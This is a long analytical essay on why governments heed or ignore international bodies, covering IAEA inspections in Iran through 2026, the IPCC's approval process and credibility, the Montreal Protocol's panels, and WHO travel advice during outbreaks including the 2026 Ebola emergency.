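In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Later that month Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that a 2015 nuclear deal had lifted. On 19 November Grossi told the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). The next day the Board passed a resolution pressing Iran for information about its uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

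Grossi's report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026) describes what followed. In February, satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that attacks and threats had made normal inspections impossible. Grossi advised on verification at indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

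| Period | What inspectors could reach in Iran |
|---|---|
| February 2021 to 12 June 2025 | Declared nuclear sites, but no visits under the Additional Protocol |
| 13 June to early September 2025 | The Bushehr nuclear power plant only |
| By November 2025 | Bushehr and many other undamaged sites, but none of the bombed ones |
| From 28 February 2026 | Nothing at first, then Bushehr only, from June |

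The main worry is the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, that Iran had when the first attacks began. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA counts 25 kg as enough for one bomb, so by that measure the stock is enough for about ten. The agency aims to check such material every month, but by the start of December 2026 it had not done so for nearly eighteen months.

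### Is the agency partisan?

Iran's leaders say the IAEA prepared the way for the war. On the day the Board found Iran in non-compliance, they called the finding political and said no IAEA report had used that word, according to Iran International. That may be true, but under the statute the Board decides whether to use it. Inspectors had reported uranium particles, missing equipment and scrubbed buildings, and governments then voted on whether these amounted to non-compliance. The charge of political bias is easier to support against the Board, where the United States and its allies drafted the resolution, than against the laboratory results.

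After the bombing began, an Iranian spokesman accused Grossi of supplying a "final pretext" for it. *UN nuclear chief Grossi denies Iranian blame for war* (Stickings, 2025) reports his reply that it was "absolutely absurd" to call an IAEA report a green light for an attack. He had said only that he could not determine whether the programme was peaceful. He then told CNN that there was no evidence of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Iranian spokesman called this "too late", but Grossi would probably not have said it during the war if he had been trying to help Israel. Netanyahu has also said that he ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024, seven months before the Board voted.

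Iran has a better argument about what Grossi said of the attacks. Its diplomats complain that he condemned Russian strikes on Ukrainian nuclear plants more strongly than Israeli strikes on Iranian ones. The agency says it condemned both equally, according to Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025). On 13 June 2025 Grossi told the Board that nuclear sites must never be attacked, and he recalled resolutions by the agency's members that call such attacks a violation of the UN Charter. In the agency's account of that statement, he did not accuse Israel of breaking the rule. Dawn reported in June 2026 that Iran's deputy foreign minister claimed Grossi had never condemned the attacks and was at the disposal of the West. It is an exaggeration to say he never condemned them, but Grossi has been much more specific about Iran's breaches than about its attackers'.

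The most serious accusation is that inspections help attackers choose targets. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, has said that only the IAEA knew the location of the first site struck, a plant making fuel for a research reactor, according to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog's credibility* (2025). This is doubtful, because the IAEA had named a fuel plate plant at Isfahan in published reports for years, and Israel had spies in Iran. Iran has not produced evidence of a leak, but it did catch two inspectors who had taken pages describing the interior of the Fordow enrichment plant to Vienna in May 2025. The agency returned the pages, expressed regret and said they contained nothing that compromised security, but Iran barred both inspectors.

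Iran has reason to worry even without a leak. In November 2026 it told other governments that the United States, as a Board member, will receive whatever inspectors learn, and that there is no solid guarantee against its use in further attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iraq could make a similar complaint about UNSCOM, but Blix's one-way rule for intelligence would not solve Iran's problem, because Board members get the agency's reports as part of their job. Withholding information also suits Iran because the missing uranium is one of the few things it has left to bargain with.

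### Access at the start of December 2026

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran said its key sites would stay closed until a final deal, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported. The talks have since stalled. Inspectors visited Bushehr in September but have still not seen any of the bombed sites. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains uranium.

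Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions allow, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The IAEA has suggested gradual technical steps to bring inspectors back. On 29 November Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, ruled out inspections of threatened or attacked sites as long as the agency refuses to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

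The Board has also not used its remaining formal power, which is to report Iran's breach to the Security Council. On 10 June 2026 it voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to deplore Iran's failure to remedy the breach, but the resolution again postponed the report. Russia and China, which opposed the 2025 finding, could veto any new Council measure against Iran, and the United States, which is at war with Iran, could veto any measure against itself.

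## How did the IPCC come to be believed without any power over governments?

IPCC authors review published research and judge how reliable it is. The IPCC does no research of its own and inspects nobody. Governments can ignore its reports without penalty, yet they use them as the common factual basis for climate negotiations, even when they dislike the findings. One reason is that governments take part in producing the reports.

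### From outline to approved summary

Every six or seven years the IPCC publishes reports from three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways of limiting it, followed by a shorter synthesis. *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the IPCC by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, describes how the reports are produced. Governments elect a chair and a Bureau of scientists, and approve an outline of each report. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the Bureau chooses among them. More than a thousand scientists take part as volunteers.

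Outside experts review the authors' first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Review editors check that the authors have dealt fairly with the comments, but the lead authors decide what their chapter says. Reviewers sent more than 90,000 comments on the drafts of the 2007 reports. The 2021 physical science report alone received about 78,000, and its 234 authors had to answer them while assessing some 14,000 publications.

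Governments can shape a report well before drafting begins. According to *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", in some cases because oil producers wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change.

Governments have the most influence at the end, when they approve the summary for policymakers, which is a few dozen pages long. Their delegates meet the lead authors for a week or two and go through it sentence by sentence. A sentence passes once no government objects, and the authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters. According to *Politics of approval*, a scholarly account, governments often receive the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens.

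Governments accept the full report, which can exceed 2,000 pages, as a whole rather than negotiating its text. According to an IPCC factsheet (2021), accepting it means recognising it as comprehensive, objective and balanced. After that, authors may change a chapter only to correct minor errors or make it consistent with the summary. This rule led to a dispute in 1996, when the physicist Frederick Seitz accused the climate scientist Ben Santer of corrupting the science by revising a chapter after governments had met. The IPCC replied that Santer had followed its procedures, but the episode showed how easily critics can portray government involvement as interference.

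### What approval buys and what it costs

The IPCC's statements about human influence on the climate became firmer as the evidence accumulated.

| Year | What governments approved |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Natural variability might explain much of the warming so far; clear detection of a human effect was at least a decade away |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence |
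| 2001 | Greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the recent warming (at least a 66% chance) |
| 2007 | Very likely (at least 90%) |
| 2013 | Humans had extremely likely caused more than half of it (at least 95%) |
| 2021 | Human influence on warming was unequivocal |

Saudi Arabia and Russia were among the governments that approved the 2021 wording. A minister can't easily dismiss a sentence as foreign propaganda when the ministry's own delegates agreed to it. The IPCC's early caution also helped, because it was hard to accuse the panel of rushing when it had waited until 2021 to remove the last doubt.

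A dispute in 2018 shows how far this protection goes. The Paris climate conference had invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. When governments met in Incheon, South Korea, to approve the summary, Saudi Arabia objected to a passage saying that national pledges under the Paris Agreement were too weak to keep warming to that level. The session ran a day over before the Saudi delegation gave way. The finding stayed in the summary, but it refers to "nationally stated mitigation ambitions" instead of the treaty's term, "nationally determined contributions".

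Two months later, at the climate summit in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report they had helped to approve. The United States had already announced that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. The conference instead welcomed the report's "timely completion". So governments can distance themselves from a text they have approved, but these four objected to the word "welcome" and offered no rival findings.

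The approval process also removes content from the summaries. In Berlin in 2014, several governments objected to charts that grouped countries by income and showed emissions rising fast in upper-middle-income countries, which include China. The charts were removed from the summary. The economist Robert Stavins, a lead author, complained in an open letter that governments had also cut about three quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation, because each deleted whatever made it uncomfortable. The full report, which few ministers read, kept the material.

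It also takes time. The 2022 session on limiting climate change was due to end on Friday 1 April but ended on Monday 4 April, the day of publication, and journalists had to wait several hours for the report.

Some of the caution comes from the scientists themselves. In 2007 they projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the end of the century. They left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets because they did not think they could estimate them, and no one in government had demanded a lower figure. The next report made an allowance for these changes and projected 26 to 82 centimetres.

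### Credibility, relevance and fairness

The most influential explanation of why governments use some assessments and ignore others comes from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), which studied water management in the United States, international crop research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. It found that users must see information as credible, legitimate (mainly meaning that the procedure was fair) and salient (meaning that it bears on a decision they face and arrives in time). *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a later article on the same research, concluded that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they improve all three at once.

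Weakness in one quality can undermine the other two. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which governments largely ignored because its authors asked questions that interested scientists more than treaty negotiators. The IPCC's early weakness was fairness. Participants from developing countries complained that the process included too few of their scientists and too little of their perspective. Each working group now has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

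Improving one quality can also damage another. Involving governments makes an assessment more relevant and makes them more likely to accept it as fair, but outsiders may suspect that politicians have altered the science. The IPCC manages this conflict by letting governments choose the questions and negotiate the summary while scientists control the chapters. It also keeps its reports "policy-relevant" but not "policy-prescriptive", a formula that the UN has since adopted for its scientific panel on AI.

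The theory is better at explaining failures afterwards than at predicting them, because whenever a government ignores an assessment, an observer can usually find some quality that the assessment lacked. The audience also judges whether an assessment has the three qualities, and a government that dislikes a finding has a motive to call the process unfair.

### The Himalayan glacier error

In its 2007 report on impacts, the IPCC claimed that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The claim came from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine article about one Indian glaciologist's views. Later studies expect the region to lose between a third and two thirds of its ice by 2100, so the date was too early by generations.

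During review, the Japanese government asked how certain the authors were about the claim, but they did not fix it. The claim never appeared in the summary for policymakers, so delegations did not go over it line by line. When a paper published by India's environment ministry disputed the idea of rapid melting in November 2009, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". Two months later the IPCC admitted that the claim was poorly substantiated and expressed regret.

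In November 2009, somebody published thousands of emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, many of whom had contributed to IPCC reports. Critics took the emails as proof of manipulation, though several inquiries found that the scientists had not falsified data. India's environment minister said the country could not rely on the IPCC alone and would have its own network of scientists study the effects of climate change.

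A document of nearly 3,000 pages will always contain some mistakes. If it makes 10,000 factual claims and reviewers miss one error per thousand, ten errors will be published. The IPCC's slow and dismissive response damaged it more than the mistakes did.

In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council to examine the IPCC's procedures. The twelve reviewers, led by Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton University, did not examine the science. They judged the assessment process successful overall, but found that the impacts report assigned high confidence to some statements with little evidence behind them, and to others that were too vague to refute. They criticised IPCC leaders for appearing to advocate particular policies. They also recommended a small executive committee to handle urgent matters, including corrections,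 between the yearly meetings of governments, with three independent members from outside climate science.

The IPCC adopted many of the recommendations. At its session in Kampala, the IPCC (2011) revised its rules for reviewing drafts and approving summaries. Around the same time, it introduced a procedure for correcting errors, a conflict-of-interest policy, and guidance that newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources. It also set up the executive committee, which had held its 137th meeting by early 2026 (IPCC, 2026). But it filled the committee with its own office-holders and left out the independent members meant to give it credibility.

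Evidence that trust recovered is indirect. In surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in November 2008 to 57% in January 2010, then returned to 70% by September 2012. The recession may explain part of the fall, and the question was about warming, not the IPCC. The behaviour of governments is better evidence. They asked for the 1.5°C report in 2015, and India continued to approve the IPCC's reports. According to the IPCC, its sixth assessment, completed in March 2023, supplied the science for the first global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years.

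The IPCC's projections also held up. In 2020 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 model projections published since 1970, including those in the IPCC's early reports, with the observed warming. Ten matched, and 14 did after the researchers adjusted for differences between assumed and actual emissions.

### Why the next reports have no date

The quarrel over the seventh assessment, by contrast, is about relevance and fairness. Governments agree that the physical science report should appear in spring 2028. Developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries also want the reports on impacts and on limiting climate change published that year, to inform the second global stocktake, which ends at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya have resisted speeding up the work to meet that date.

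By the end of the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa, delegates had reduced seven proposals to four. Bomzan (2026) listed them in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

| Physical science | Impacts | Limiting climate change | Reports out before the late-2028 summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |
| May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
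| May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |

The last timetable came from submissions by Saudi Arabia and India. India said it was concerned about the meaningful participation of scientists from developing countries, and argued that the IPCC exists to do more than monitor one treaty. Saudi Arabia complained that reviews overlapped and that governments had too few staff to keep up. Kenya asked for a schedule that would let developing countries participate fully.

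The other side suspects a pretext. A source in a developed country's government told AFP that some of the arguments were "quite obviously quibbling" (*UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet*, The Jakarta Post, 2026). Saudi Arabia and Russia sell oil and gas, so both would benefit if the stocktake went ahead without a new report on cutting emissions. That motive doesn't explain Kenya's position, and the small island states that want the reports soonest are developing countries themselves.

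The complaint about participation also has a real basis. In December 2026 the IPCC resumed the suspended session online. More than 30 African countries had warned that poor electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to attend, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten had managed to. Such low attendance weakens the IPCC's position, because it asks governments to accept its results on the grounds that they took part.

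According to Bomzan, governments in 2017 considered the mismatch between the IPCC's seven-year cycle and the stocktakes planned for every five years. They discussed shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with updates halfway, or writing special reports for each stocktake, but could not agree on any of these.

The dispute has spread to the budget, because paying for an authors' meeting on a certain date can imply a timetable. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reports that the IPCC was already short of money after the United States withdrew. Without a 2027 budget, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it had. Members finally agreed on a partial budget, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". In its announcement, the IPCC emphasised that work on all planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline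 talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

Members postponed the decision on the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said in April that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he is right, the governments that wanted a slower timetable have already got much of what they wanted without winning a vote. The authors, whom the Bureau chose in August 2025, are writing without knowing their final deadlines. A special report on cities is still due in March 2027.

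### Belief, action and the ozone layer

Belief in the IPCC's findings has not led to matching action. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were roughly 65% higher in 2024 than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. Many countries have cut their emissions, and global emissions might have grown faster without the reports, but nobody can measure how much faster.

Efforts to protect the ozone layer went very differently. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers, and scientists expect the ozone hole over Antarctica to close around 2066. The Protocol also relies on expert panels, which assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. These panels have no more power over governments than the IPCC does.

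The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, gives its scientific and technical panels stronger backing than the climate treaties give the IPCC. Members may not trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join. Richer members have contributed more than $4 billion to a fund that covers developing countries' extra costs of switching. When the panels report that faster cuts are possible, members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone. After an IPCC report, nearly 200 governments each decide separately how to respond.

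Scientists can also check compliance without entering any country. CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, stays in the air for about 50 years, so sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys roughly a fiftieth of the stock each year. This allows the same kind of bookkeeping that the IAEA does at a nuclear plant:

emissions = natural destruction − fall in the stock.

In the 2010s the air held about 5.5 million tonnes of the gas, of which about 110,000 tonnes disappeared each year. If measurements show the stock falling by only 55,000 tonnes a year, the other 55,000 must be new emissions. Much of that leaks from old foam and refrigerators, but this leakage should decline slowly. If the stock starts falling by only 40,000 tonnes a year, emissions have risen to 70,000 and somebody is probably making the gas again.

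In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13 thousand tonnes a year since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. In 2019 another team, using stations in South Korea and Japan, traced 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. Global emissions in 2019 were about 18 thousand tonnes lower than in 2018 and back to their level of a decade earlier.

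China had much to lose by protecting a few illegal workshops, because it had received money from the fund, had promised to stop production, and had larger industries that used legal substitutes. A government that burns coal faces no comparable embarrassment, since it reports doing so openly and often breaks no rule.

The nature of the problem, rather than the work of the panels, probably explains most of the ozone treaty's success. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and by the late 1980s the largest, DuPont, was developing substitutes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted in 2007 that American officials had estimated the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it over $3.5 trillion in benefits, mainly from avoided skin cancers. On those figures, the United States would have gained even by acting alone. By contrast, fossil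 fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy, and most of the benefit of one country's emissions cuts goes to other countries.

The panels did contribute something that the IPCC doesn't. Edward Parson's 2003 history of the ozone negotiations gives much of the credit to the technology panel, which recruited engineers from the industries that used CFCs. The engineers identified substitutes they would have to work with themselves, and the panel's reports gave governments confidence that stricter targets were achievable. The IPCC describes options and their costs, but it may not recommend any to a government.

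Methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, is a useful test because it came under the same treaty and expert panels. American strawberry growers had no equally good substitute. Developed countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but the United States asked for exemptions year after year, often larger than the experts thought necessary, and kept them until 2016. Use still fell steeply, so the treaty had an effect, but progress was slower where switching was harder.

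Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases that replaced many CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate strongly. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, the first climate treaty to set emission limits, covered them, but their use kept growing. In 2016 governments placed them under the Montreal Protocol instead, with its fund and trade measures, and agreed to reduce them by 80 to 85% over about three decades. By then chemical companies were selling replacements, and they supported the change.

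## Why did governments disregard the WHO's advice in health emergencies?

Unlike the IPCC, the WHO tells governments what to do, sometimes within days of learning about an outbreak. Governments usually accept its account of the disease, including which countries have it, but many ignore its most regular advice, which is to keep borders open.

### From a cluster of cases to an emergency

The International Health Regulations, which the WHO's members rewrote in 2005, bind 196 countries. A government that detects a worrying outbreak must assess whether it is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. It must always report even a single case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS or a new type of human influenza.

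The WHO doesn't have to wait for a government to notify it. It searches news reports, social media and messages from doctors, and asks governments about what it finds. They must send a first reply within 24 hours. Between 18 May and 28 August 2026, the WHO (2026) identified 76 signs of possible Ebola cases in 23 countries and territories and checked them with national authorities. Tests and investigations ruled out 70, and the other six were real. If a government refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other governments when the danger justifies it. It can offer to send a team, but it can't enter a country without that country's consent.

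For the worst outbreaks, the Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting the affected government and a committee of outside experts. They then issue temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), a legal commentary, explains that these don't bind governments. But a government that goes further than the recommendations must have scientific grounds, restrict travel no more than necessary, and tell the WHO within 48 hours. The WHO can ask it to reconsider but can't penalize it.

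### Four outbreaks

SARS, a severe form of pneumonia, appeared in southern China in late 2002. The regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so the WHO had no clear legal authority over SARS. In April 2003 it nevertheless advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and the neighbouring province of Guangdong, and later to Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto. Visitor arrivals in Hong Kong in April and May fell by about two thirds compared with the previous year, though fear of the disease would have kept many people away anyway. Canada protested, and the WHO withdrew its warning about Toronto after a week. In May the WHO's members endorsed its actions.

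In each of the next three outbreaks, the WHO gave the opposite advice. When the new H1N1 influenza virus spread from Mexico in April 2009, the WHO recommended against closing borders. Argentina, Cuba, Ecuador and Peru suspended flights from Mexico anyway, and China quarantined healthy Mexican visitors. The political scientist Catherine Worsnop compiled data on each government's barriers for a 2017 article in the *Review of International Organizations* and estimated that roughly a quarter of governments had imposed them.

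In August 2014 the WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa and advised against any general ban on travel or trade. Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare (2017), in the WHO's *Bulletin*, searched online for the travel rules of all 196 countries bound by the International Health Regulations. They found that 58 had exceeded or disregarded the advice, including 43 that barred foreigners who had recently been in the worst-affected countries. A panel that the WHO appointed to review its response also found that nearly a quarter of WHO members had gone against the advice.

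Governments widely disregarded the advice during COVID-19. About a week after declaring an emergency on 30 January 2020, the WHO knew of 72 governments restricting travel, only about a third of which had reported their measures as the regulations require. By 20 April, according to the UN's tourism agency, all 217 destinations it monitored had restrictions.

| Outbreak | WHO's advice on travel | Response | What the researchers counted |
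|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | Postpone non-essential trips to listed places | Arrivals in Hong Kong down by about two thirds | Visitors |
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | No restrictions | Roughly a quarter of governments imposed them | Barriers to trade as well as travel |
| Ebola, 2014 | No general ban | 58 of 196 governments went further | Entry bans and other substantial limits |
| COVID-19, 2020 | No restrictions | 72 governments within about a week, all destinations by April | Official notices and news reports, then a survey of destinations |

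The counts aren't strictly comparable, because Worsnop's includes bans on pork, which can't transmit the virus, while Rhymer and Speare's could miss rules that weren't published online. But the difference between a quarter and everybody is too large to come from the counting. The SARS result is also weaker evidence of the WHO's authority than it seems, because in 2003 the WHO advised people to stay away, which frightened travellers and nervous governments already wanted to do.

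### What the WHO did in January 2020

Critics of the WHO blame its handling of China for the collapse of its authority during COVID-19. The order of events matters because what the WHO knew changed from week to week.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The WHO asks China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, which it had learned of a day earlier from a public notice by the city and from online reports |
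| 3 January | China replies and reports 44 cases |
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome on their own initiative; China gives sequences to the WHO the next day |
| 14 January | The WHO tweets that Chinese investigators have found no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission; one of its scientists tells reporters the same day that limited transmission is possible |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people, and WHO staff begin a two-day visit to Wuhan |
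| 22–23 January | The emergency committee splits, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declares no emergency; China locks down Wuhan |
| 28 January | Tedros meets President Xi Jinping in Beijing, and they agree that foreign experts will visit |
| 30 January | Tedros declares an emergency, with 82 confirmed cases in 18 other countries, advises against travel restrictions and praises China |

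Critics accuse the WHO of repeating Chinese claims it couldn't check and then praising a government that had withheld information. Police in Wuhan had reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues, and several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus more than a week before anyone published the genome. The WHO's advice against travel restrictions also suited China, which was complaining about them.

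The defence of the WHO's public praise for China is that the agency depended on China for every case report and might have received less information if it had criticised the government openly. In internal recordings that the Associated Press obtained in June 2020, WHO officials complained about the government they were publicly praising. One said China was sharing information only "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster.

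Being courteous to China seems to have gained the WHO some visits but little data. Its experts toured the country in February 2020 and reported usefully on how it had slowed the virus. But the team that went to Wuhan a year later to study the origin of the pandemic couldn't obtain the raw records of the first patients, as Tedros complained. During SARS, the then Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, had publicly criticised China's secrecy. Within weeks China dismissed its health minister and raised its count of cases in Beijing from 37 to 339. A military doctor had by then exposed the real numbers to the press, so Brundtland's criticism can't fully explain these changes, but it didn't lead China to shut the WHO out.

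The WHO's members asked for an independent review, and Tedros appointed Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, to lead it. Their Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in May 2021 that the WHO could have declared an emergency by 22 January, eight days before it did, and that the regulations themselves slowed it down. The panel recommended that the WHO be free to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice.

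The Panel was harsher about what governments did after the declaration, calling February 2020 a lost month in which most countries waited to see what would happen instead of preparing tests, protective equipment and contact tracing. Governments that ignored the advice about borders also ignored most of the rest, including parts that had nothing to do with China, so an earlier declaration might have achieved less than critics of the WHO assume.

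### Why a government might keep quiet

Travel bans can discourage governments from reporting outbreaks, because they can see what happened to others that did. Mexico lost almost a million overseas visitors in five months after the H1N1 outbreak, and about $2.8 billion in tourist spending. In November 2021 South African scientists announced a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron, and Britain, the European Union and the United States restricted flights from southern Africa within days. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans amounted to punishing the country "for its advanced genomic sequencing".

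Suppose that reporting an outbreak leads to restrictions that cost the country *R*. If the government says nothing, the outbreak may die out before anyone abroad notices, with probability *q*. Otherwise the world finds out later, when the disease has spread further, and the country loses a larger amount *L*. Counting only its own losses, the government should report if

*R* < (1 − *q*)*L*.

Suppose reporting an outbreak would cost a government $500 million (*R*), and being caught hiding it would cost $2 billion (*L*). The government should report only if the chance of the outbreak passing unnoticed (*q*) is below 75%. If other governments refrained from bans and *R* fell to $100 million, it should report unless *q* exceeded 95%. The WHO's right to use unofficial sources lowers *q*. If journalists and doctors' messages cut *q* from 80% to 50%, the expected cost of hiding would rise from $400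 million to $1 billion, more than the original $500 million cost of reporting. The formula leaves out what the outbreak costs other countries, so they can't rely on the affected government to count it.

In January 2025, the WHO announced that people in north-west Tanzania had probably died of Marburg disease, a relative of Ebola. The health minister replied that tests had found no Marburg. Six days after the WHO's announcement, Tanzania's president confirmed the outbreak at a press conference with Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general. The WHO had learned of the suspected cases without an official notification, and publishing the information made it hard for the government to keep denying the outbreak.

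Some governments report outbreaks even when doing so harms them. The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) has reported repeated Ebola outbreaks, and it needs foreign laboratories, money and staff to contain them. A richer country that expects to cope alone has less to gain from an early report. A lack of clinics and laboratories can also cause long delays, even when nobody is hiding an outbreak.

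### Do declarations provoke bans?

The WHO has worried that declaring an emergency might itself cause the restrictions it advises against. Partly for this reason, its committee advised three times against a declaration during the 2018 and 2019 Ebola outbreak in eastern DRC, before supporting one in July 2019. Worsnop's 2017 article *Provoking Barriers* examined when governments imposed restrictions during the 2014 Ebola outbreak and argued that the declaration had prompted some of them. But the WHO declares emergencies when outbreaks are growing, and governments also respond to that growth, so timing alone can't fully separate the effect of the declaration from the effect of the outbreak.

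A declaration can also help a government defend its restrictions at home. Research on COVID-19 cited by Völkerrechtsblog found that governments routinely invoked the WHO's declaration in emergency decrees, and that national courts considered it when they judged whether restrictions were lawful. So a government can use the WHO's finding that an outbreak is dangerous to justify a measure the WHO opposes. Waiting to declare doesn't solve this, because it also delays the money and staff a declaration is supposed to attract.

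### What the new rules change

Governments amended the regulations in June 2024, and most of the changes took effect in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. The amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading or likely to spread widely and is overwhelming health systems. They also set up arrangements to finance poorer countries' preparations and a committee to help governments carry out the rules. They do not give the WHO the right to enter a country, and they set no penalty for unjustified travel bans.

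The WHO's members adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025, after a committee approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. It deals more with supplies than with borders, and it states that the WHO has no power to order lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans. Under its central bargain, countries will quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous germs. In return, participating manufacturers will make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO as they produce them, and donate at least half of that.

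The bargain addresses another reason governments keep quiet. In 2007 Indonesia withheld bird flu samples because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. The agreement can't open for signature until governments adopt an annex that settles who must share what and on what terms. They missed their target of adopting it in May 2026, and on 20 July the WHO (2026) reported progress but said that they needed more talks. In October a UN declaration on pandemics, which the WHO (2026) welcomed, reaffirmed governments' commitment to cooperate.

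### Ebola in 2026

In September 2025, the WHO ended the emergency it had declared about a year earlier over mpox, a viral disease that causes painful sores. That outbreak didn't lead to a wave of entry bans like those of 2014, but the next emergency did.

On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola in the DRC and Uganda. He was the first Director-General to do so before convening the emergency committee, which agreed two days later. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the reasons. The DRC had eight confirmed cases but 246 suspected ones, and no vaccine or treatment was approved for this species of the virus. Two infected travellers with no apparent link were found in Kampala within a day of each other. Tedros judged that the outbreak didn't meet the criteria for the new pandemic level.

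The same statement told governments that border closures "have no basis in science" and push people towards unmonitored crossings. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) repeated the advice more mildly on 22 May, recommending against suspending flights or refusing entry.

The United States had already announced a ban on 18 May, the day after the declaration, for non-citizens who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan (Scientific American, *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads*, 2026). Jordan and Bahrain followed on 19 May, and Canada on 27 May with a 90-day ban (Reuters, *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates followed in early June (The National, *Ebola virus*, 2026), and Saudi Arabia later that month (Egypt Independent, *Due to Ebola, Saudi Arabia suspends travel and entry from 3 countries*,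 2026). All of these bans except Jordan's covered South Sudan, which still had no confirmed case by late August.

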